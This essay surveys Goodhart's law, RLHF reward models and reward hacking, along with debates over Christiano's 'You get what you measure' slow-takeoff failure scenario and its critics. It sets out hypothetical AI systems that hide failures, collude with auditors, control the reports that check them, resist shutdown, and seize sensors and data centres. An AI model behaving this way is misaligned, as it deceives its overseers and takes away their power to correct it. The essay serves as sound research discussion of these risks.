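# Goodhart's law and getting what you measure under a slow AI takeoff

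## Proxies, optimisation pressure and slow takeoff

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a less useful guide once people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made it in 1975 about monetary policy, and others have since applied it to schools, companies, public services and artificial intelligence. It matters for AI because developers build AI systems by scoring them. Most current AI approaches optimise metrics, as Thomas (2019) wrote in *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*. If the score differs from what people want, a system that excels at raising the score may do badly at what they want.

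In a slow takeoff, very powerful AI would arrive over years, with weaker systems already at work throughout the economy. Goodhart's law raises the worry that people might keep using scores that guide AI well enough today as the systems grow stronger and take over more of society's work, and that at some point those scores might start to guide the systems wrong.

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) gives a classroom example that illustrates most of the terms used here. A teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, and announces that part of the grade will depend on how many questions each student asks. Learning is the **true goal**, which is what the teacher wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. The number of questions is the **proxy**, a measurable stand-in for learning. It tracked learning reasonably well before the announcement, but afterwards a student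 can earn marks by asking anything at all, and the lesson may fill up with questions that get in the way of learning. How badly this goes depends on the **optimisation pressure**, which is how hard someone searches for options that score well on the proxy. Few students will look for ways to raise their count if questions are worth two per cent of the grade, but many will if they are worth half.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) generalise this in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. The true goal G and the proxy M each assign a value to every possible state of the world. The decision-maker doesn't know enough to act on G, and so accepts only states in which M is above some threshold. Raising the threshold is one way to apply more pressure. A **Goodhart effect** occurs when the optimisation itself weakens or reverses the link between M and G. A thermometer that left the factory broken is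 a bad proxy, but this is not a Goodhart effect because optimisation didn't cause the fault. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial), and they single out AI because the size of the effect depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy.

### Three wordings of the law

In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation and chose the money supply as a more manageable intermediate target. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to pick the measure that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart, who advised the Bank of England, describes this in *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog. He acknowledges that the oil shock and the turmoil of 1973–74 would have done some damage anyway, but it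 seemed remarkable that the worst breakdowns came in the measures the banks had targeted.

At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart turned this into a law, stating that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". According to the account, this was a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper theory. Part of the mechanism is simple, though. Financial institutions can readily invent new types of asset, as the mathematician McIntyre (2000) points out in a short note on the law, and an official count drawn up earlier will miss them. According to the same account, authorities that have set a target also have a reason to show that they met it, and may ignore manipulation of the figure when they see it. The people best placed to notice that a proxy is failing may therefore benefit when the figure looks good.

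The social scientist Donald Campbell reached a parallel conclusion, which Manheim thinks came first. Under Campbell's law, the more weight governments give an indicator when making decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

The sentence most people quote as Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a ..." comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote it in a 1997 article on audit in British universities. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in a glossary of research practice, notes that the context was examination results.

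These wordings make different claims. Goodhart was talking about a statistical relationship that a policymaker relies on, while Campbell was also talking about harm to the activity being measured. In the classroom, Goodhart would object that the teacher can no longer use the question count to judge who is learning, and Campbell would object that the lesson has got worse. The note *Goodhart’s and Campbell’s Law are different* makes much the same distinction, and quotes Cat Hicks's remark that people who discuss such failures mostly mean Campbell's law.

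Strathern's version is the broadest, and it drops Goodhart's qualifier "tend to" and Campbell's "the more". Taken literally, it is too strong. Height correlates with skill at basketball, but Manheim observes that the best few players among very tall people are unlikely to be the tallest. A coach who picks by height alone will miss them but will still do better than one who picks at random, so height has become a worse proxy but is still useful. For AI, Campbell's graded version is probably the most useful of the three, because the worry is about what happens as the pressure rises.

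Almost fifty years later, Goodhart returned to the subject in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023). The paper models a statistician who fits a prediction formula, such as a lender's credit score, to unmanipulated data and then publishes it. Later applicants can alter their own data, at a cost, to get a better prediction, and they make the largest changes to the items with the most weight. If altering an item by an amount *a* costs *ca*²/2, and the item has weight *β* in the formula, the applicant's best choice is *a* = *β*/*c*, which raises the score by *β*²/*c*. Doubling the weight on an item therefore quadruples the error that gaming introduces.

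Hennessy and Goodhart also show how a lender can correct for gaming. A lender who knows *c* can work out the gaming in advance and subtract it from everyone's score. The predictions are then as good as before, although applicants still waste effort on manipulation that gains them nothing. But the lender has to know what manipulation costs and anticipate how people might do it, which is difficult even for credit scores.

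### How a model learns from a score

People outside the lender's model game it, whereas training an AI system is itself a search for a high score.

A modern AI model is in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers. During training, the model produces an output, a scoring rule rates it, and an algorithm changes the numbers slightly in whatever direction would have raised the score. This happens an enormous number of times. Nobody writes the final behaviour by hand. Training makes whatever raised the score more likely, including behaviour the developers never thought of.

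For a language model, the long first stage of training uses a score that a computer can work out exactly: how much probability the model gave to the word that actually came next in a text. Helpfulness has no such formula. The common substitute is **reinforcement learning from human feedback**, or RLHF. People look at two answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. From many such choices developers train a second model, the **reward model**, which takes an answer and returns a single number as a prediction of how highly people would rate it. In the usual recipe, the gap between two answers' numbers stands for the chance that a person would prefer one to the other:

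P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two answers. If r_A is one point higher than r_B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%, and if it is two points higher, the chance is 88%. The language model is then trained to produce answers that score highly, and the reward model can score millions of answers that no person will read.

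This puts one proxy on top of another. The true goal is an answer that is good for the user. A rater's choice stands in for that goal, though the rater may be in a hurry or may not know enough to judge well. The reward model's number then stands in for the rater's choice. Training directly optimises only that number, so the language model can learn to exploit mistakes made by either the raters or the reward model.

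**Reward hacking** is scoring well on the proxy by a route the designers did not intend. TDWI's *Goodhart's Law and AI* (2026) gives two well-known cases. In a simulated boat race, the trained agent drove in circles collecting bonuses and never completed the course. In another experiment, researchers rewarded a robot for moving quickly, and training produced a very tall body that fell over, which covered the distance faster than walking. Neither system malfunctioned, since each did what its score rewarded. Anyone watching can see these failures, but the flaws in a legal strategy or a subtly wrong piece of research are much harder to see for the person who has to grade it.

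Researchers also need a way to say how far training has moved a model, and for this they commonly use the **KL divergence** (short for Kullback–Leibler). It compares the probabilities that the trained model gives to possible outputs with those that the starting model gave:

KL = Σ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) )

The sum runs over all possible outputs x, where p is the trained model's probability of giving x and q is the starting model's. The result is in nats because the logarithm is natural. If a model at first gives each of two answers half the time, and training shifts this to 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.37 nats. If the trained model always gives the same answer, the divergence is about 0.69 nats. If training doesn't change the probabilities, it is zero.

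In experiments, the KL divergence between a trained model and its starting point serves as a rough gauge of how much optimisation pressure the model has undergone. In RLHF, developers often subtract a multiple of it from the reward to discourage the model from moving far from that starting point. KL divergence measures only how far a model has moved, so a model that has learned to flatter can be the same number of nats from its starting point as one that has learned to give better answers.

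### What "slow" means

AI Impacts, a research group, describes takeoff as AI going from a small influence in the world to an overwhelming one. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a different test, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He debated this test with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of the fast view, in a written exchange in 2021. Christiano described a fast takeoff as one in which growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky did not accept even that description, and expected output to stay roughly on trend until a sudden end.

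Christiano's slow takeoff is extremely fast by ordinary standards. At 3% annual growth, the world economy doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. If a one-year doubling followed immediately, the economy would quadruple in five years, which would still count as slow under Christiano's definition but as moderate on Bostrom's scale.

Some writers would drop the word "slow". The post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead, because a smooth takeoff might well take less calendar time. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* goes further and argues that when the two curves are overlaid, the "slow" one is higher at every point, because useful AI arrives earlier. Yudkowsky objected that this graph holds fixed the date at which superintelligence comes within reach, whereas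 he thinks the slow curve should peak later than the fast one. The disagreement is about which date to align the curves on, and the test itself does not settle this.

Another weakness of the test is that world output is itself only a proxy for the influence of AI. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually and still have little effect on the economy until shortly before it became transformative. Economic statistics would then show rapid change despite gradual progress in the laboratory. The situation Christiano had in mind when devising the test matters most for Goodhart's law. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano expects weaker AI to have radically transformed the world before the most powerful systems exist. AI systems would then already be doing much of the work, and people would be judging them by whatever can be measured.

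A slow takeoff is safer than a fast one in one respect, because it might let developers keep fixing faults as they are found. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives the example of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to break its own rules. When someone finds a jailbreak today, the developer can patch it in the next version, whereas a fast takeoff might require developers to close every such hole before release. But someone has to notice a fault before it can be patched. A jailbreak is easy to notice because the forbidden text appears on the screen, while the first visible sign that a proxy no longer tracks its goal may be an excellent score. How much the extra years help therefore depends on why proxies that look fine now would fail later, in which distinct ways they would fail, and whether anyone would notice.

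## The scenario in which easily measured goals come to steer society

The best-known account of how proxies could work at first and then fail across a whole society is Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). The essay describes two ways things might go wrong, neither of which is the stock scenario of a malicious AI that takes its makers by surprise. In Part I, "You get what you measure", people slowly lose control of a world full of AI systems that are good at raising scores. Part II concerns AI systems that seek influence, and its scenario ends more abruptly. The essay is short and mostly abstract, and readers have argued since about what exactly Part I claims.

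### The argument in five steps

Part I comes down to five premises:

1. Trial and error works well for goals whose results people can measure soon, and badly for other goals.
2. Machine learning widens this gap, because it can search through vastly more options than people can.
3. Companies, police forces and legislatures put AI to work on proxies for what people want, and the proxies eventually come apart from the true goals.
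4. For a while people notice the failures and repair the proxies. As the world grows more complicated, the repairs become too hard for people and pass to AI systems, which people again have to choose by proxy.
5. Human reasoning loses its hold on events, and society's course depends mainly on the easily measured goals that powerful AI systems pursue.

To illustrate the first premise, Christiano imagines trying to get Bob to vote for Alice. A campaigner can try many ways of persuading people like Bob and keep the ones that work, or build a model that predicts Bob's behaviour and search for whatever would lead him to vote for her. If the campaigner instead wants to help Bob judge whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, no measurement will show in time whether this has worked. Bob may say he feels better informed, but a skilful persuader could get him to say that too. The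 campaigner has to understand why a piece of advice is good for Bob, which trial and error alone doesn't teach.

Christiano also contrasts reducing reported crime with preventing crime, and increasing someone's wealth on paper with increasing their actual control over resources. In each pair, the first goal is easier to measure and is a proxy for the second, and modest efforts to achieve it will often help with both.

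Christiano only sketches the case of law enforcement, but the stages in between might go as follows. A city that wants less crime can't observe crime directly, so it counts complaints and asks residents how safe they feel. An early AI system that plans patrols reduces complaints by reducing burglaries, because that is the best method it can find. A stronger system searches more widely and finds methods that lower the count without reducing crime. Donald Hobson, commenting on the essay, suggests that such a system might make the crime report forms longer. People would soon notice, and the city might ban the longer forms and add a survey of victims. The next system must also do well on the survey, and it keeps whichever methods nobody has objected to.

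After many rounds of this, checking the police requires comparing more footage, records and testimony than any human team could get through, so the city buys an AI auditor. The city picks the auditor whose findings best match the records it already trusts. By the end of Christiano's version, the force maintains a false sense of security, hides its failures, suppresses complaints and manipulates or coerces the public. The police chief may still want less crime, but has no independent way to measure it.

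### Why ease of measurement, and why AI

All of this can start without AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked in the comments whether Christiano was describing a future catastrophe or current events. Tobias Baumann, another commenter, accepted that organisations chase what is easy to measure, but doubted that AI would make this worse. He argued that a generally intelligent system should also be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure.

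Christiano replied that "machine learning" mostly refers to methods that either try many things and do more of what worked, or consider many things and do whatever a model predicts will work. Both need a result to check against. But he agreed that advanced AI need not have this limitation. The essay is explicitly about what happens if people fail to solve *intent alignment*, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. The second premise is therefore a forecast about which methods developers will use when the stakes become high.

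A more awkward objection is that ease of measurement is only one of many things that make AI progress uneven. Machine learning has also done better where huge datasets exist. A country's GDP is easy to measure, for example, but there are at most a few hundred data points on it, far too few to train a large model. Machine learning has also been weak at working out cause and effect. Someone could write a worrying story about a world that is good at everything except causal reasoning, so it's unclear why this scenario should single out measurement.

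Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replied that he expected deep learning to overcome the other limits eventually. He found the point about datasets somewhat convincing, but expected it to matter less as models learned from unlabelled data. He also expected models to learn to do what people mean instead of what they measure, but thought this was the most likely of these advances to fail.

Another reason to treat measurement differently is that its errors are harder to notice. A model that lacks data or misunderstands causes will usually score badly, so its developers will see the problem and have a commercial reason to fix it. When the score itself is wrong, they get no such warning, and making the model more capable may only widen the gap between the score and what it is meant to measure.

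### The scenario also covers general AI

Readers can easily take Part I as a warning about narrow tools, such as news feeds and advertising algorithms, that blindly push up one number, because it talks so much about trial and error. The scenario looks weak on that reading, since a system would need broad knowledge and long-term planning to suppress evidence of police failures for years against creative opposition. A system with those abilities could surely understand what "less crime" means.

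Christiano has since said that he never meant to restrict the argument to narrow systems or systems without their own goals. The AI in Part I may understand the world very well, but people don't understand the systems they are choosing between. They can only work by trial and error, running the systems and keeping whichever scored well.

Developers can't run millions of year-long trials, so they would train such a system mostly on short tasks with quick feedback and rely on the lessons carrying over to long ones. Optimists expect the system to learn something like "follow instructions", because it sees instructions throughout training and, for most of that time, isn't good enough at fooling its raters for any other aim to earn more reward. Christiano worries that it would instead learn "do whatever the person giving instructions would rate highly". The two aims lead to the same behaviour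 except where the system could fool the rater, and in those cases the second earns more reward. Developers who judge by ratings would also struggle to tell which aim the system had learned.

He doesn't think the bad outcome is certain. He has argued against pessimists that people who really try have at least a 25% or 50% chance of getting AI systems to generalise well, and against optimists that the chance is at most 50% or 75%. The scenario depends heavily on how trained systems generalise, which the 2019 essay barely discusses.

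### Part II and influence-seeking

The AI systems in Part I pursue the proxies people gave them, while those in Part II pursue something else and do well on the proxies only as a means to it. Training favours whatever scores well, and a system that seeks influence and understands its situation will score well because doing so helps it gain influence. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems, but thought it very plausible that it would by default. Trying to filter them out by favouring systems that seem well-behaved would also reward those best at seeming well-behaved.

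In the police example, a Part I system hides crimes because that improves its figures. A Part II system keeps its figures good as long as this helps it stay in place. Christiano imagines one that abruptly starts seizing resources and defending itself when people try to shut it down. He expects an unrecoverable failure to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when many automated systems could fail together. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in the comments that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from such a collapse, and so a reason to police one another. The alignment writer Wei Dai answered that they might still gain more from a catastrophe than from working within the rules, and pointed to the Chinese commanders who became warlords in the early twentieth century without much coordination.

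The two parts reinforce each other. When people oversee a complicated economy only through proxies, influence-seeking systems have many opportunities to gain influence, and they could then prevent people from ever repairing the proxies. Christiano linked the two parts more closely in response to Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, who complained that readers were concluding that no AI would ever take over by force. Christiano conceded that Part I was in a sense misleading. It covers the last period in which people could still have changed the outcome, and that period might look brief to an onlooker, with a takeover following perhaps a year or so later. He later classed catastrophic versions of "you get what you measure" as a kind of misaligned power-seeking, and called such power-seeking "the main way the problem is locked in". Part I is therefore better read as an early stage of a takeover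 than as a separate, milder outcome.

### A version in which every repair works

Christiano's longer narrative, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), concentrates on the fourth premise, the repair of proxies. It assumes that society handles AI more competently than he expects and that the technical problem is harder than he expects. "Outer" alignment is about choosing the right thing to reward. In the story, training gives AI systems the goals that developers reward, so the influence-seekers of Part II hardly feature.

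AI systems run factories, design drones and manage investments. Soon nobody understands the designs well enough to evaluate them directly, so people judge them by their results. Some early failures are embarrassing. An AI adviser puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city after making sure that messages from the city still look fine.

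People fix all of these. They penalise the adviser if a fraud comes to light later, replace audited figures with the corrected ones, and check on the city by satellite. They audit the auditors and install hundreds of extra cameras. The AI systems learn to avoid anything people would later recognise as a problem, and for a long time life improves by every measure people have.

But each repair also makes success depend more on nobody reporting trouble later. An AI system can achieve that by preventing trouble or by controlling the reports, and by this stage machines build the sensors, carry the messages and investigate the complaints. People train AI watchdogs to look for danger, but the sceptical ones always claim to have found a problem that they can't demonstrate in terms people would understand, so people gradually stop responding to the warnings. Eventually machines seize the sensors and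 data centres, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. They replace the training data with images of perfect news, so that everything is ideal by the measures they were optimising.

The 2021 story ends more darkly than the scenario Christiano had in mind for Part I in 2019. He told Shulman then that by rewarding actions that lead to videos people rate as acceptable, developers could probably build systems that really do avoid killing people. He expected this to break down eventually, though quite late. In the 2021 story, the same kind of proxy remains in use until the systems control the cameras.

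The story also gives a specific reason why the speed of takeoff matters. In it, the world takes about three years to go from slightly strange to unrecognisable, and Christiano guesses at a range of 3 to 30 years. He thinks a much slower takeoff would be significantly less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems. People in the story can improve their sensors only by having good new ideas about what might go wrong, and human ideas arrive far too slowly for the automated economy. Extra years would give people time to have those ideas, but would help much less if they were spent adding more cameras of the kind people already had.

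### When the pressure comes from competition

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Andrew Critch, 2021) starts from competition between companies, whereas Christiano's two accounts start from a badly chosen goal. In this scenario, software firms sell an AI assistant that helps managers make more profitable decisions, and managers find that it can do almost all of their work. Companies that are slow to automate fall behind. The most automated companies trade increasingly with one another in materials, construction and manufacturing, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.

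People receive many cheap goods, which makes it hard to show in court that the companies are doing harm. Regulators lose track of what the companies are doing, and even the boards can't tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people are sure that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The web then uses up resources that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and atmospheric oxygen.

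Critch tells this story three times with different details. Companies automate their managers first in one version and their engineers first in another. In the third, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom, and stricter countries either relax their rules or fall behind. All three versions end the same way. Critch's point is that if competition is driving the process, fixing or shutting down any one AI system or company will just let another take its place. Critch would try to make all the systems care about human survival, but would also reduce the competitive pressure itself.

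However, a company whose AI faithfully served its owners could also automate fully, join the same network of trade and produce just as efficiently, so it isn't clear why competition should take anything away from the owners. Competition alone could do the damage only if faithful AI were slower or more expensive than the alternative, or if the companies harmed people who own no shares in them. The first possibility leads back to Christiano's problem, since faithful AI may be slower or more expensive precisely because it is hard to measure whether an AI is faithful.

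*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) puts more weight on institutions. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI can fill these roles, institutions lose a reason to look after human interests, even though nobody has given them a new goal. Voting and consumer choice also weaken, and losses in one area spread to others, as when companies that no longer depend on workers use their wealth to influence politics. In this account, a police force with perfectly accurate crime figures might still stop serving residents because the city's revenue no longer comes from them, so better measurement would do little to solve the problem.

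### Why people might not be able to reverse it

If voters came to dislike what their police force had become, they could presumably vote to switch the AI off. Clarke (*Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, 2020) thought Christiano had not made clear why this would fail. Clarke proposed five mechanisms that could lead to **lock-in**, a situation that people can no longer change even if they realize it is bad.

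Three of the mechanisms would delay a response. One is a collective action problem, in which a police chief who gives up the AI may report more crime than rivals who keep it, and lose the job. Another is regulatory capture, in which people who profit from the systems lobby to protect them. Clarke cites the $17 million Facebook spent lobbying the US government in 2019, when regulators were considering new rules. The third is ambiguity about whether anything is wrong, since defenders could point to excellent figures while critics would have only a vague sense that life ought to be better.

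The remaining two could make the situation permanent. People might come to depend on the systems as they now depend on electricity, and lose the skills to replace them, because few would pay for medical or law schools once AI did most medical and legal work. The AI systems might also oppose any change that would lower their scores. How far they would go depends on how general they are. A system that only minimised complaints by the end of each day might offer better protection to people who didn't complain. A more general one could divide its opponents or cut funding for research into AI that pursues harder-to-measure goals. In a comment on Clarke's post, Shah said he expected lock-in mostly because of dependency and opposition.

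Clarke looks for these mechanisms in history. Companies went on burning fossil fuels because any that stopped would have lost out to competitors, and lobbying and doubt about the science slowed governments. Early farmers may have had worse health than hunter-gatherers, though researchers dispute this, but farming supported larger populations that displaced their neighbours and could not return to hunting and gathering. Shah found New Zealand the most apt example. Māori tribes sold land to the British for guns and tools, and a tribe without guns risked devastation by those that had them. In 1848 the British bought over 30% of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. Around 540 chiefs signed a Māori translation of the Treaty of Waitangi, and trade at first made many Māori better off. Once the British were established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war.

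These cases show that each mechanism can operate, but they are weaker evidence for the scenario as a whole. Climate damage is hard to reverse for physical reasons. The settlers in New Zealand had their own purposes from the start, so that history looks more like Part II than like a proxy that went wrong. Clarke chose cases in which people got stuck, and leaves the search for cases in which they didn't to future work.

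Shulman doubts that a half-controlled world would last. In his exchange with Christiano, he argued that if people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo much of the damage, but that if they had lost the power to do that, they would soon lose nearly everything else. Another commenter replied that a somewhat aligned system might aim at the wrong thing when asked to solve alignment, and that people would need to be able to check its solutions. Alignment research is hard to check, so it may be among the first places where a bad proxy does serious harm.

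### How bad it would be

People who find Part I plausible disagree about what living through it would be like. When Shah imagines a version that does not turn into Part II, he usually pictures everyone alive leading a great life, with room for love, honour and justice, but with little say over the future. Daily life in this picture would be better than it is now, but the outcome would still be a disaster for someone who values everything that could exist in the distant future, because by Shah's estimate more than 99% of that potential value would be lost. Shah once described this picture to about six people interested in AI safety. All of them found Part I convincing but expected everyday life to be worse than it is now.

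Clarke sets out a wider range of outcomes. At the bad end, people slowly die out, as insects do now, because far more powerful beings pay them little attention. Or they might live without disease or ageing but spend their time in addictive and unrewarding virtual worlds, with no real freedom. At the better end, people correct the proxies often enough for the proxies to capture much of what people value. Clarke thinks Christiano had in mind something between these. In that world, life is better than today, but human values are only one influence among many and people can use perhaps 1% of the resources within reach. Clarke saw no clear reason to think this was the most likely outcome.

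Hobson, who also commented on Clarke's post, thinks the comfortable versions can't last. A powerful enough system could best achieve almost any simple goal by making the world look nothing like it does now, and people would survive only if some system was specifically trying to keep them alive. Hobson allows that decades of milder trouble might come first. In the 2021 story, too, health and happiness rise at first, but people end up dead or powerless. Whether the world Shah describes would last depends largely on whether AI systems would leave people alone once they no longer needed human approval.

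### How researchers weighted the scenario

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) provides the most direct evidence of expert opinion on Part I. The survey went to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divide the probability among Part I, Part II, a single hostile superintelligence, war, deliberate misuse and anything else.

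The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other". Respondents disagreed widely, though. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 89% of respondents gave at least two scenarios 10% or less. Respondents' median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 (picked at random) to 6 (completely certain).

The figures are conditional, so they don't estimate how likely Part I is overall. They also predate the release of ChatGPT by more than two years. Clarke and colleagues defined Part I as a permanent loss of some influence over the future, and told respondents to exclude cases in which Part II or the hostile superintelligence also occurred. A respondent who agreed with Christiano that a world of easily measured goals would probably end in an AI takeover would have had to count most of that probability outside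 Part I. The median for Part I therefore applies only to the version without a takeover, which Christiano came to regard as the less likely one.

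## The argument over whether people would notice and correct it in time

In the 2019 essay, Christiano suggested that people might not be able to tell when his scenario had started, a possibility that makes it much more worrying. As society goes off course, there may be no single moment when most people agree that it has.

This is a claim about agreement, and some people could still know that something was wrong, such as the residents whom the police had coerced in the police example. But they would be arguing against good figures and a persuasive explanation of them, and no event would settle the argument. In his exchange with Shulman, Christiano added that the videos developers used to judge AI systems would still look fine after things had gone wrong. Anyone who asked whether robots were killing people would get a truthful no. To see the real problem, people would have to work through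 facts too complicated for them to understand.

### Four ways for a fault to stay hidden

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth gives a more detailed account of how people could miss the problem. In most technical fields, engineers try a design, see what goes wrong and try again. Wentworth thinks that humanity probably survives if this also works for AI, and that anyone worried about extinction should therefore study the cases in which it doesn't. Two such cases were already familiar, one in which AI improves so suddenly that nobody gets a second try and one in which a system deliberately deceives its testers. Wentworth adds several that require neither sudden improvement nor deliberate deception.

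In Wentworth's first example, a software executive worried about bugs pays developers for every change that reduces the error messages on a dashboard, and docks their pay for changes that increase them. The developers fix a few bugs, but they also stop writing code that reports errors, so the software fails silently. The dashboard improves while customers have as much trouble as before. Wentworth thinks RLHF works the same way. Raters can't penalise a fault they overlook, so training removes the faults they see and favours the kinds they regularly miss. Even a weak model would drift in this direction. He expects that a company building very powerful AI may well see some warning signs, train until they disappear, and believe it has fixed the problem.

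The second example concerns not knowing what to ask. Someone asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that people can build in a garage. The generator works, and the plans spread online. Nobody thinks to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb, though the model would have said yes. Testing the generator doesn't reveal the danger, because nobody turns it into a bomb during the tests.

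Wentworth argues against the obvious remedy of having an AI suggest the questions, using the example of a medieval lord whose enemy knows how to make gunpowder. One adviser warns the lord that the strange mixture of coal, brimstone and filtered dung will explode. Another says the ritual lets the enemy see from afar. The lord doesn't know enough chemistry to judge between them, and to test the mixture he would have to make explosives in his own yard on the instructions of an adviser he can't trust. One reader of the essay applied this to the fusion case, arguing that thinking to ask about the bomb doesn't help people who can't evaluate the model's answer. Being unable to check answers therefore looks like a deeper problem than not knowing what to ask.

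Some harms take too long to appear for people to notice them in time. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and a laboratory test would have had to run for decades, on a huge scale, to reveal that it made people less intelligent and more aggressive. Wentworth finds this instructive because such damage could leave a society less able to deal with later problems. A commenter objected that the inventors knew lead was harmful and sold it for profit. If so, the case is mainly about people failing to act on a known harm. The commenter suggested the damage CFC gases did to the ozone layer as a better example of a surprise. But that example also supports the view that people would correct problems in time, because governments agreed to restrict CFCs in 1987, thirteen years after chemists first warned about them.

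People who can't judge something themselves usually consult an expert, and Wentworth's last mechanism is that they may choose a bad one. Someone who knows little about software has trouble telling good engineers from bad. Wentworth thinks this holds in most fields, and that people forget it outside their own. A physicist may find a newspaper article on physics absurd, then turn the page and trust the foreign news. Clients can't learn to choose better experts by trial and error if they never find out that an expert was wrong. The city that bought an AI auditor for its police force was in this position.

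These mechanisms are all plausible, but Wentworth concludes from them that trial and error is almost certain to fail to align very powerful AI. A critic in the comments objected that he treats the method as either working or failing, when RLHF fixes some problems and hides others, so a society could fix enough of them to survive. Wentworth replied that such middle cases are rare. He argued that companies already fix whatever their customers and engineers notice, so extra research of the same kind would matter only if the ordinary process fell just short. The critic also pointed out that Wentworth was relying on Christiano, who thinks the effect is far weaker. In 2019 Christiano's median expectation was that people would solve the alignment problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. The examples show how faults can stay hidden, but not how often they do or whether the hidden faults would be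 the fatal ones.

### The vinegar diet and the missing evidence

The mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm in the late 1940s. It finds the best solution to problems in which both the goal and the constraints are weighted sums, such as finding the cheapest mix of foods that supplies enough of each nutrient. Dantzig decided to optimise his own diet and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer prescribed. The first diet included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next diet included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up and ate a common-sense diet.

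*Critiquing “What failure looks like”* (2019) argues against Christiano that when people get a powerful new tool, they try it on everything, quickly notice where it gives absurd answers, and stop using it there. Computers, for example, helped far more with problems that people could reduce to arithmetic than with other problems, but people didn't stop caring about love or justice as a result.

Shah replied that Part I applies only once AI is responsible for a very large share of the economy. He imagined more than 90%, which has no real historical precedent. Another commenter pointed out that Dantzig's program only made recommendations, which he could ignore. An AI system that acts on its own can do damage before anyone looks at its plan, and its mistakes may be harder to notice than a diet that includes a bathtub of vinegar.

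The details of the story also fit Christiano's argument better than the critic suggests. Dantzig noticed the failure at once, but none of his repairs worked, because each one removed one absurdity and introduced another. He was safe because he already knew roughly what a sensible diet looked like and could go back to it. If the computer had prescribed an ordinary-looking diet that lacked one vitamin, he might have eaten it for months. The story is good evidence that people catch ridiculous answers in areas they understand, but it doesn't show whether they would catch errors in less familiar areas.

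The same critic also saw no particular evidence of the problem in 2019, although companies had already deployed a lot of machine learning. If proxies fail gradually, the critic argued, the failure should begin to show long before AI matches people at everything. The critic asked how capable AI would have to be before any evidence appeared. Shah answered that AI still had a very minor effect on the economy. He also thought that the disputes over bias in automated decisions were early evidence, since nobody can directly measure whether a classifier is fair. Other commenters cited social media feeds as evidence too.

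Zvi Mowshowitz, meanwhile, had complained under Christiano's essay that machine learning was already making problems of this kind much worse. In the same year, one careful reader saw no sign of the scenario and another saw it well under way. A scenario with no clear moment of failure would produce this kind of disagreement, but it would also be hard to refute. The critic's request was therefore reasonable, and people who expect hidden failure should say in advance what they would count as evidence against it.

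A sceptic in another online discussion asked for an example of a task in which AI would reliably cause harm that everyone failed to notice for months or years. The sceptic argued that people notice when cars crash, websites stop working or money disappears from a bank. Someone replied that human employees quite often cause harm that goes unnoticed for that long. Programmers cut corners that nobody discovers until they have left, and officials sometimes plot against leaders who trust them.

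The sceptic saw a large difference between a fault that a model hides unknowingly and one that it hides on purpose. If the people who rate AI-written websites all have normal-sized screens, training may reward code that displays badly on large ones, without the model knowing that it is hiding anything. But customers with large screens will complain, so a fault that only the raters miss should come to light once many people use the product. A plot is harder to discover because the plotters know what they must conceal, but the sceptic doubted that RLHF would give a model this kind of foresight. The faults that matter for Christiano's scenario are those that users also miss or that a system has learned to hide from them.

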